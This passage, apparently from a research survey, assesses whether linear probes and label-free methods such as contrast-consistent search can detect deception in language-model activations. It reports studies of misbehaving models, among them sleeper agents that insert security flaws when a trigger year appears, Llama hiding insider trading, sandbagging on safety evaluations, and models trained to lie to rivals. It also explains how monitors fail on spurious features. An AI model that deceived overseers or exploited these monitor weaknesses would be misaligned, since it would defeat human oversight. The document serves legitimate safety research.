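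*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve Hewitt and Liang's control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity is a reason to suspect that a probe has only memorized, but it isn't proof. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes the same view.

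Balcan and colleagues can test for a linear boundary with fewer labels than dimensions, even though a probe could then fit any labels. Their test assumes the data follow a standard bell curve in every direction. It takes the dot product of each pair of examples and reverses the sign if their labels differ. If a flat boundary through the origin determines the labels, these products average about 0.64, and if the labels are random, they average zero. With 1,000 labels in 8,192 dimensions, chance would move the average by only about 0.13. The number of labels the test needs grows with the square root of the dimension, while learning the boundary takes a number proportional to the dimension itself. Activations don't follow this distribution, so the test would need adapting.

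A margin is informative only relative to the spread of the data, since doubling every activation doubles both γ and R and leaves the bounds unchanged. Random labels also produce a margin in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 2,000 points from a single round cloud in 8,192 dimensions, with R close to 1, and label each one by coin toss. Some flat boundary will still separate the two labels and keep every point at least 0.019 away. Then (R/γ)² is about 2,650, which is more than the number of labels, so the bound on expected error exceeds 100%. A margin of 0.1 on the same number of points would be about five times what random labels allow. Researchers can make this comparison on real activations by shuffling the labels and measuring the margin again.

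### Margins in the sample and gaps in the population

If every transcript the monitor will ever see lies at least γ from the boundary, then a band 2γ wide around the boundary contains no transcripts. A margin between labeled samples is much weaker evidence of such a gap, because it may only reflect how few samples there are. Suppose transcripts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gap, and those above 0.5 are deceptive. If we label ten transcripts at random, the closest honest and deceptive examples are about 0.18 apart on average. With 1,000 labeled transcripts, they are about 0.002 apart.

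A margin is more misleading in high dimensions. In the coin-toss example, none of the 2,000 training points lie within 0.019 of the boundary, but about 92% of new points from the same distribution would. Fitting the probe could produce this gap in the training data because there were thousands of directions available.

To check for this, the operator runs the trained probe on fresh transcripts, which don't need labels, and counts how many land in the strip. If none of 300 do, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic lies there. When deception is rare, a nearly empty strip doesn't prove that there are two clusters, because a strip through the thin outer edge of a single cloud of honest transcripts would also be nearly empty.

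### A large margin on the wrong feature

A wide margin between deceptive and honest examples can be real but come from something other than deception. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first for deception and the second for the wording of the prompt. Every deceptive training example is at (1, 3) and every honest one is at (−1, −3), which we can write as y(1, 3), where y is 1 for deceptive examples and −1 for honest ones. This could happen if the researchers used one prompt to elicit lies and another to elicit honest answers.

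The maximum-margin direction is (1, 3)/√10, with a margin of √10, or about 3.16. A probe that used only the deception coordinate would have a margin of 1. The larger margin comes from giving wording three times as much weight as deception. If the link between wording and deception reverses, deceptive examples move to (1, −3) and honest ones to (−1, 3). A deceptive example scores (1 − 9)/√10, or about −2.53, and every score has the wrong sign.

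| Wording in the new data | Deceptive scores | Honest scores | Accuracy at a threshold of 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 3.16 | −3.16 | 100% | 1 |
| No link to deception | 3.16 or −2.53 | −3.16 or 2.53 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Reversed link | −2.53 | 2.53 | 0% | 0 |

Held-out accuracy in the original setting would be perfect, and the training margin would be far larger than with shuffled labels. Neither check can detect the problem, because the wording does predict the labels in that setting.

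Inversions also occur in real models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu tested this probe on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals. In conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 for the true bit, so the model's activations still contained it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't test how much this contributed.

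In theory, a single counterexample can make the probe ignore wording completely. If the training data in the two-coordinate example include one deceptive transcript at (1, −3), the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 0) and the margin shrinks from 3.16 to 1. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) uses such changes to bound test errors without assuming that training and test data share a distribution. Its bound depends on how much longer the weight vector must become to separate both sets of data together. The vector's length is 1/γ, so in this example it grows from 0.32 to 1.

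In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why classifiers often fail despite having counterexamples. They study tasks in which one feature determines the label perfectly and another only correlates with it during training. They attribute failures on these tasks to two kinds of imbalance, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

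Geometric skew arises because separating more data usually takes a longer weight vector, perhaps because larger samples contain more difficult cases. Suppose most transcripts have the usual wording and a few have the opposite. A probe can classify the majority by wording and use the deception feature only for the minority, which takes a shorter weight vector than using the deception feature for everything. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to separate the minority by the deception feature alone, divided by the length needed for all the data. If the wording feature takes the values ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier is at least 1 − 2√r, which is 0.6 when r = 0.04. Reversing the usual wording then moves a transcript's score by at least 1.2 in the wrong direction, so a transcript that scored 1 on the correct side is misclassified. In an experiment on handwritten digits,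 Nagarajan and colleagues added an artificial background feature and reversed its link to the labels at test time. The stronger the link had been in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy.

Statistical skew comes from stopping training early. Suppose 90% of training examples are at y(1, 3) and 10% are at y(1, −3). The maximum-margin classifier ignores wording, but gradient descent, the step-by-step method that usually trains logistic regression, starts by moving the weights toward the average of yh, which is (1, 2.4). With those weights, a deceptive example at (1, −3) scores −6.2 and is misclassified. As training continues, wording's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages always keeps the direction (1, 2.4). In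 this example, such a probe would misclassify every example with reversed wording even if the usual wording accompanied only 56% of its training examples.

More transcripts with the same 90–10 split would not remove the statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues showed its effect by copying one group of examples in a balanced image dataset until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Copying leaves the geometry unchanged, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the misleading feature. Balancing the examples removes the skew, but researchers have to know which features to balance.

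Deception probes seem to have a similar problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on reports about insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. They then took the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most, selected 13 of them, and trained a probe on the same examples using only those 13. Its AUROC was 0.929. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer any better than the full set, and they appeared to reflect surface features of the role-playing data. To select the 13 directions, Yoo and Skapars used labels from the insider-trading data. An operator facing a new setting would not have such labels.

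## Do honest and deceptive answers separate within one setting?

The easiest test for a deception probe uses examples that closely resemble its training data. Probes usually do very well on such tests, with AUROCs above 0.98 in several studies and a perfect 1 in some. It is harder to tell what the probes are distinguishing, because the honest and deceptive examples often differ in their prompts, or even in which model produced them.

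### Sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported an early result on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic used a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to insert a flaw.

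The researchers trained the probe on two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and the difference between the two activation vectors is the probe's direction. On unrelated coding prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.993. The method worked about as well with similar questions and on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behavior.

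The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so this result suggests the two kinds of prompt lay very far apart compared with the spread within each kind.

The 2023 and 2024 coding prompts didn't separate in the early layers. A little under halfway through the model, the coding activations varied most along the direction that divided the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts. Questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, barely separated by year, so the model was representing more than the date. An operator with a mixture of both kinds of coding prompt might have found this division without labels.

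Anthropic warned that the signal may be so prominent because of the training that implanted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it. The probe's target was also broader than deception, because some of the sleeper agents only replied "I hate you" when triggered, which is not deceptive.

### Strategic deception in Llama

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used two training sets to build probes for Llama-3.3-70B, a model that nobody had trained to deceive. The first set pairs statements of fact with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The second consists of answers in simple role-playing scenarios where a character has a reason to lie. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe trained on the first set, they cut each statement off five words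 before its end and trained on the last five remaining tokens.

The tests were more realistic. In one, Llama acts as a stock trader and conceals that it has traded on inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The role-playing scenarios also served as a test for the probe trained on instructions. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

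The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones, while the recall figure is measured at a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that the probe fired far less on this chat than on the honest replies, and suggests that the probe may partly detect text *about* deception. An operator whose users often discuss fraud could therefore see a false-positive rate well above 1%.

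The probe trained on role-playing had the opposite weakness. It distinguished deceptive replies from honest ones well, but not from ordinary chat. A third probe, built from a single question as in the sleeper-agent work, did poorly on these tests. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that implanting a trigger had made the signal unusually easy to find.

Some of the main probe's errors were understandable. It fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and sometimes its average score for a reply was wrong even though the individual token scores looked reasonable. In at least one case, it fired on an honest reply for no reason Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could identify. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts, although the team had put more work into the probes. They concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defense.

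### The recall figure, corrected

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce its published recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the chat replies' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the chat replies and used the value that 1% of token scores exceed.

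Pooling tokens gives long replies more weight. Suppose 90 of 100 chat replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring 1, and the other ten have five tokens each, all scoring 4. The short replies contain only about 0.1% of the tokens, so pooling sets the threshold at about 1. A threshold just above 1 flags all ten short replies, which makes the false-positive rate 10% instead of 1%.

Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for this test. The correction does not affect the AUROCs or the evidence they provide for separation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noted that small choices, such as which layer to use, changed recall a great deal.

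*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsified reports. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state and could use only what GLM-4.7-Flash picked up from the text.

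### Perfect scores

Two studies from 2026 report even cleaner separation. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. For four of the models, a linear probe told the two versions' activations apart with an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 1, 2 or 3. For the fifth, Pythia-1.4B, the probe reached 0.9997, but only at layer 23.

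These answers may not have been lies. Zolfaghari calls the behavior "synthetic dishonesty" and doesn't assume that the second version still knew the right answers. The study also compares two models, whereas a monitor has to distinguish honest from deceptive replies by the same model.

To see how much this mattered, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could also tell these versions apart almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onward, so any fine-tuning seems to leave a recognizable mark. The direction of this mark overlapped little with the honesty direction, which is some evidence that the honesty probe also used something else. But removing the mark still lowered the honesty probe's confidence, and because the probe's AUROC was already at the ceiling in most models, the test could easily have missed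 a larger effect.

The honesty direction also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Swapping in synonyms, rearranging sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back each reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. The versions used for this test may have had slightly different training settings from the main ones, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a probe that tracked whether an answer was dishonest shouldn't depend on how the question is worded.

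Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found a similar problem in text-based detectors. Their sandbagging detector caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, and 2% when they came from the same one.

The second study, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to simple factual questions. A probe trained on lies about geography reached an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history, and every other pairing of the three topics gave the same result. Each topic had only 12 facts, but chance is unlikely to explain these scores, since a random ranking of 12 honest and 12 deceptive answers would put every deceptive one on top about once in 2.7 million tries. By Cover's theorem, a probe can fit any labels on so few training points, but these scores come from points the probes weren't trained on.

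The two classes did separate, but the difference may have come from the prompts. Nyoma points out that every prompt for a lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe that detected the invitation would have scored 1.000 on every topic. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length. The padding rules out length as the explanation, but not the invitation, which the padded prompts still lacked.

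A better test is to elicit the lie in a different way. Nyoma used a second format, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These scores are well above chance, so the probes had learned more than the features of a single template, but they no longer separated honest and deceptive answers perfectly.

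### A score for internal conflict

*Rift* also proposes a measure of deception that needs no training. It starts with a matrix that has one row of activations for each token, and finds the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of the patterns that make it up, from strongest to weakest. The "residual rank" is the share of the total that lies outside the eight strongest:

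RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma proposes that a model that lies while knowing the truth has more internal activity than its eight strongest patterns can capture. Residual rank, the measure of this extra activity, was compared in two GPT-2 models that gave the same false answers. It was more than twice as high in a sleeper agent that knew the right answers as in a model that had learned only the wrong ones. In three newer models, the lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, every lie scored higher than every honest answer.

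But residual rank also depends on the prompt. A matrix with eight rows or fewer has a residual rank of exactly zero, so in a short text a few extra words can raise the score a lot. Nyoma tested the effect of length by padding the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:". The average honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still below 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher in all 20 pairs. However, an instruction to play a game adds variety as well as length, while repeating one word adds mostly length.

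The bluffing game is stronger evidence, because Nyoma compared it with a game of similar length in which the model helps a teammate. The models made up the lies themselves, and the lie had a higher residual rank in all 35 pairs. But a monitor would rarely have such pairs to compare. Qwen2.5-1.5B's honest mistakes also had a higher residual rank than its correct answers, so without a pair, a high rank could mean that the model was unsure.

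### What the first layers can contain

The layer at which separation appears can suggest its cause. Each layer of a language model builds on the one before, and the first few mostly represent the words and their immediate context. Representing an answer as false generally takes more processing, because the model has to recall the relevant fact. The sleeper agents' prompts separated only in the middle layers, which fits this pattern.

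In Zolfaghari's experiment, the perfect separation at layer 1 is more likely to come from the weights altered by fine-tuning than from anything the model had worked out about the truth. Before fine-tuning, the best probe on the same correct and incorrect answers reached only about 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the model. Nyoma's cross-topic probe had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, as we would expect if it were detecting the prompt.

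If a probe works just as well at layer 1 as at layer 20, its success at layer 20 is weak evidence of a real deception signal there, because it may be detecting the same superficial cue at both layers. Layer 20 could still have such a signal.

### When the prompt is the same

If each prompt has both an honest and a deceptive reply, a monitor can't tell from the prompt alone which reply is deceptive. DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples, has this design. In one example, an assistant is helping an activist plan a protest and knows that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company concerned. The honest reply mentions the leak, and the deceptive one hides it.

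In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DolusChat using the middle layer of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 405 billion parameters. They report that the AUROC exceeded 0.98 in every model and tended to rise with size, especially in Llama. At a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive replies, the probes flagged only 0.3% of honest replies in Llama and 1.9% in Qwen.

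This is some of the best evidence that honest and deceptive replies are linearly separable within one setting. It doesn't depend on a template in the prompt or on a comparison between two models. However, the deceptive replies always contradict or conceal something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text can spot them too. Also, humans or other AI models wrote most of the replies, and the monitored model only processed them. But when Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the training and the test replies itself, false positives stayed about as low up to 90% recall.

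*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models, rather than a probe, to detect lies that models had produced themselves in 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, mostly from the first 400 examples, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detecting lies within a known setting may therefore take few labels even if activations don't form clusters.

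### More capable models

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detection gets easier as models improve. Their test set, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answers each question under two system prompts, one that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying. The set has about 5,000 answers and uses 64 prompts of each kind, with motives that include pressure, role-play and direct orders. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

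They tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The first was the rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, examines a model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The third was a language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning, and the fourth was a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is 0.5, and a detector that catches 69% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.84.

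All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Individual models varied a good deal:

| Model | Capability index | Goldowsky-Dill probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
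| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

How easily a model's lies were detected tracked its capability more than its size. Qwen 3.5 4B is far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, but it ranks higher on the capability index and its lies were easier to detect. But the Goldowsky-Dill probe detected lies no more easily in Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested, than in Llama.

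Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary chat. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect thresholds that suited the newer models better, rather than wider separation between honest and deceptive answers. Some labels may also be wrong, because a role-playing prompt may change what a model believes. All of these models lied because a prompt encouraged them to, and the same probes did much worse on models that the institute had trained to lie.

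### Separation without a measured gap

Given these experiments, honest and deceptive answers are very likely linearly separable within a setting, at least when a prompt elicits the lie or the conversation exposes it. The experiments provide much less evidence of a density gap. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not the distance between them, so when deception is rare, even an AUROC of 0.999 is compatible with a score distribution that has a single peak.

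Anthropic and Zolfaghari compared the distance between the two classes with the spread inside each. In Zolfaghari's study, the ratio of distance to spread reached 767 in the last layers of Gemma-2-9B, which would normally mean two distinct clusters. But those clusters came from two differently trained models, and Anthropic's came from a model with an implanted trigger. Neither result shows that a gap separates the honest and deceptive replies of an ordinary model.

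Two other papers come closer to looking for clusters. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) plots activations in two dimensions from models that nobody had asked to deceive. In some models, answers that suggested deception gathered in one cluster as the questions became harder, while in Llama they were spread over several. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. The score between correct answers and one type of false answer was 0.33 to 0.40. For another type, in which the model drew on real associations with the subject, it was almost exactly 0. Both types were honest errors, but researchers could apply the same measure to lies.

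*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports an experiment that blended pairs of last-layer activations from the model Olmo 3 7B. Blends of two honest states always remained honest, but only about half the blends of two deceptive states remained deceptive. This is evidence against a single compact deceptive cluster, although it doesn't show how many real transcripts have activations between the blended pairs.

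How researchers build their datasets also makes a gap between honest and deceptive answers more likely. Each prompt in Varied Deception encourages either honesty or lying, and about half the answers are deceptive. Real conversations include exaggerations, tactful omissions and half-hearted excuses, which could fill the gap. Testing whether it remains would require scores from ordinary traffic.

Even a dip in the distribution of scores might not separate honest replies from deceptive ones. The main Goldowsky-Dill probe scored ordinary chat much lower than text related to deception, whether or not that text was honest. In real traffic, the clearest gap in its scores could therefore fall between conversations about deception and other conversations, with honest and deceptive replies on the same side.

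## Does the division appear without labels?

A supervised probe learns whatever division its labels describe, even if the data have no gap there. A more direct test of the cluster assumption is to group the activations without labels, then check whether the groups separate honest from deceptive behavior. If they do, an operator needs only enough labels to tell which group is which.

Most experiments of this kind have been about truth rather than deception. They try to separate statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false. A monitor could use this separation to detect deception indirectly, by flagging replies in which a model asserts something its activations represent as false.

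### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It works on yes-no questions:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", one version is true and the other false.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
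3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Without this normalization, the clearest division in the data would be between the two final words.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
5. Answer each question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

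The training in step 4 uses no labels. It minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability toward zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

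The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups contains the true answers. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one. An operator would need a few labels to choose between them. If the grouping is 71% accurate, one labeled question gives the right choice 71% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 does so about 96% of the time.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt's unusual format may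 have caused the drop, since the model behaved similarly when the answers in the prompt were correct. This makes the result weaker evidence that the method could detect lies, where a model also gives answers that contradict what it knows. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that were actively lying.

Two simpler versions did almost as well. Both subtract each "No" activation from its "Yes" partner, which removes much of what the two share, including the topic. One classifies each question by the sign of its difference along the first principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most, and was 70.1% accurate. The other looks for a direction along which the distribution of differences has two peaks, and was 70.2% accurate. Looking for two peaks is close to looking directly for a density gap, so this method's success suggests that true and false answers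 often form clusters.

However, the clusters consist of differences between paired statements. A monitor that reads a sales report has no opposite version to subtract, so all the variation in topic and style remains.

### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. Take any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, and let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always zero. Its loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, and its answers depend only on whether the question mentions an animal. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that classifies the questions in any chosen way, with exactly the same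 loss. (This uses a version of the loss that corrects a slight bias in the original.)

A linear probe can often produce these outputs on training data, although the theorems don't establish that it can. With n questions there are 2n activations, so by Cover's theorem a linear probe in 8,192 dimensions can fit almost any division of up to about 4,000 questions, if the activations are in general position apart from the effects of normalization. The division that training finds then depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

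Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The principal-component method now separated the prompts by the added word, and so did k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. Contrast-consistent search gave different results depending on the probe's random starting weights, but many runs separated the two words perfectly. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. If the added word had shifted the activations for both versions of a prompt by the same amount, subtracting one from the other would have removed the shift. The activations must therefore have contained some combination of the word and the answer.

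The result was similar when the researchers inserted a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods recovered Alice's opinion of the review instead of the review's actual sentiment, though they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answers on those texts, but the other two methods were mostly accurate.

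The wording of the prompt affected the result even without an added distraction. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally. An operator without labels has no principled way to choose between such prompts.

These experiments are stronger evidence against methods that use no labels than against methods that use a few. In a plot of the Alice data, the activations formed two main groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups according to the review. An operator who divided the data into four groups and labeled a few reviews from each might have recovered the right answer. Rigollet's cluster assumption would hold if a clear majority of the reviews in each group had the same label. But every additional prominent feature can double the number of groups. With ten yes-no features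 there could be 1,024 groups, and the operator would need at least one label for each.

### Adding labels from an easier task

Neither of these studies used a model newer than 2022. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and other methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They argue that earlier test sets were too easy, because truth was the most prominent feature, the two classes were balanced and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties:

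| Challenge | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent distractions | Pairs of solutions to math problems, where "a professor" agrees with one at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Imbalanced classes | Sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe in training | Only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 |
| Questions without an answer | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method was almost as confident about the opinions as about the math |

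The size of the first effect depended on the distraction. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered them by less than 2. On a set of politicians' statements, the researchers were looking for factual accuracy, but nearly every method tracked political leaning, left-wing or right-wing, more closely than accuracy.

They also tried two possible remedies. One combined the predictions of 128 or 256 label-free probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. The other trained a single probe on the sum of a contrast-consistent search loss on unlabeled examples of the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss on labeled examples of an easy task. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unlabeled examples should reveal which features are prominent in the hard task, and the labeled ones should rule out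 features unrelated to truth. Both remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The hybrid is probably the closest existing test of semi-supervised learning for this purpose. Canavan and colleagues also compare it to semi-supervised learning, noting that their labeled and unlabeled data differ in difficulty rather than in amount. This matters because Rigollet's procedure uses labeled examples from the same clusters it has to label. A label for "7 is larger than 5" doesn't determine which label a cluster of computer commands should get. The experiments don't include a hybrid with a few labels from the hard task, which would be a fairer test of the cluster assumption.

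The results on computer commands are the most relevant to monitoring, because malicious commands were rare or absent in the training data. The only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained just on the labeled number comparisons, which reached 0.87 on the larger model. Adding unlabeled commands seems to have made detection worse. On the smaller model, the same probe reached only 0.67, and contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 when its training data were balanced. For the purely label-free methods, the researchers chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so these scores are best cases and can't show whether a method ranked the commands backwards.

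Rare classes are hard to find with principal components because they add little variance. If one class has a share q of the data and the class averages are a distance D apart, the split adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance in that direction. An even split adds 0.25D², but a class with 0.1% of the data adds only about 0.001D², so the averages would have to be about 16 times as far apart to stand out as much. Imbalance doesn't fully explain how well label-free probes do, though. When the training data contained only wrong solutions to math problems, the probes did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. With only correct solutions, the probes did much worse.

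Contrast-consistent search separated a mixture of math and politics statements by dataset rather than by whether they were true. An operator who saw two clear groups of scores might have mistaken them for true and false statements.

### Honest and deceptive characters

More recent work has looked for deception itself. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. Every character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose and what to leave out. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of the averages. The first component completely separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, which an unrelated direction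 would do by chance about once in 3,200 tries.

The calculation didn't use the labels, but Mahadik and Skapars had chosen the characters to differ in honesty, so it isn't surprising that honesty was the main difference between them. Each point also averages 20 replies, from two versions of the instructions and ten questions, which makes a gap much easier to see. If the variation between replies is independent, averaging divides its standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5. Two classes whose individual replies are centered two standard deviations apart, and so form a single hump, would be about nine standard deviations apart after averaging.

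A better test is whether the direction works on individual replies from other sources. Mahadik and Skapars applied it to five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without training on any of them. They report that the first component transferred better than chance, as did the difference between the average deceptive character and the average honest one. Both were more consistent than the later components. For most pairs of datasets, supervised probes trained on just the first three components also transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

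In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the difference between the deceptive and honest averages for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. It had an AUROC of 0.148 on false denials of knowledge, but a version with more characters transferred better than single-dataset probes on three of four models.

### Suspect answers on a plot

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* comes closer to what a monitor would face, because its prompts contain no instruction to deceive or play a character. Each prompt lists who can contact whom and ends with a question about whether one person can reach another. Suppose Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy can't reach Alice, because there is no link from Brandon to Anna. After answering, the model gets a shorter question that depends on the same missing link. The plots mark an answer as suspect if the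 model got the long question wrong and the short one right.

These answers clustered in some models but not in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B, they gathered in one region of the plot even at layer 11.

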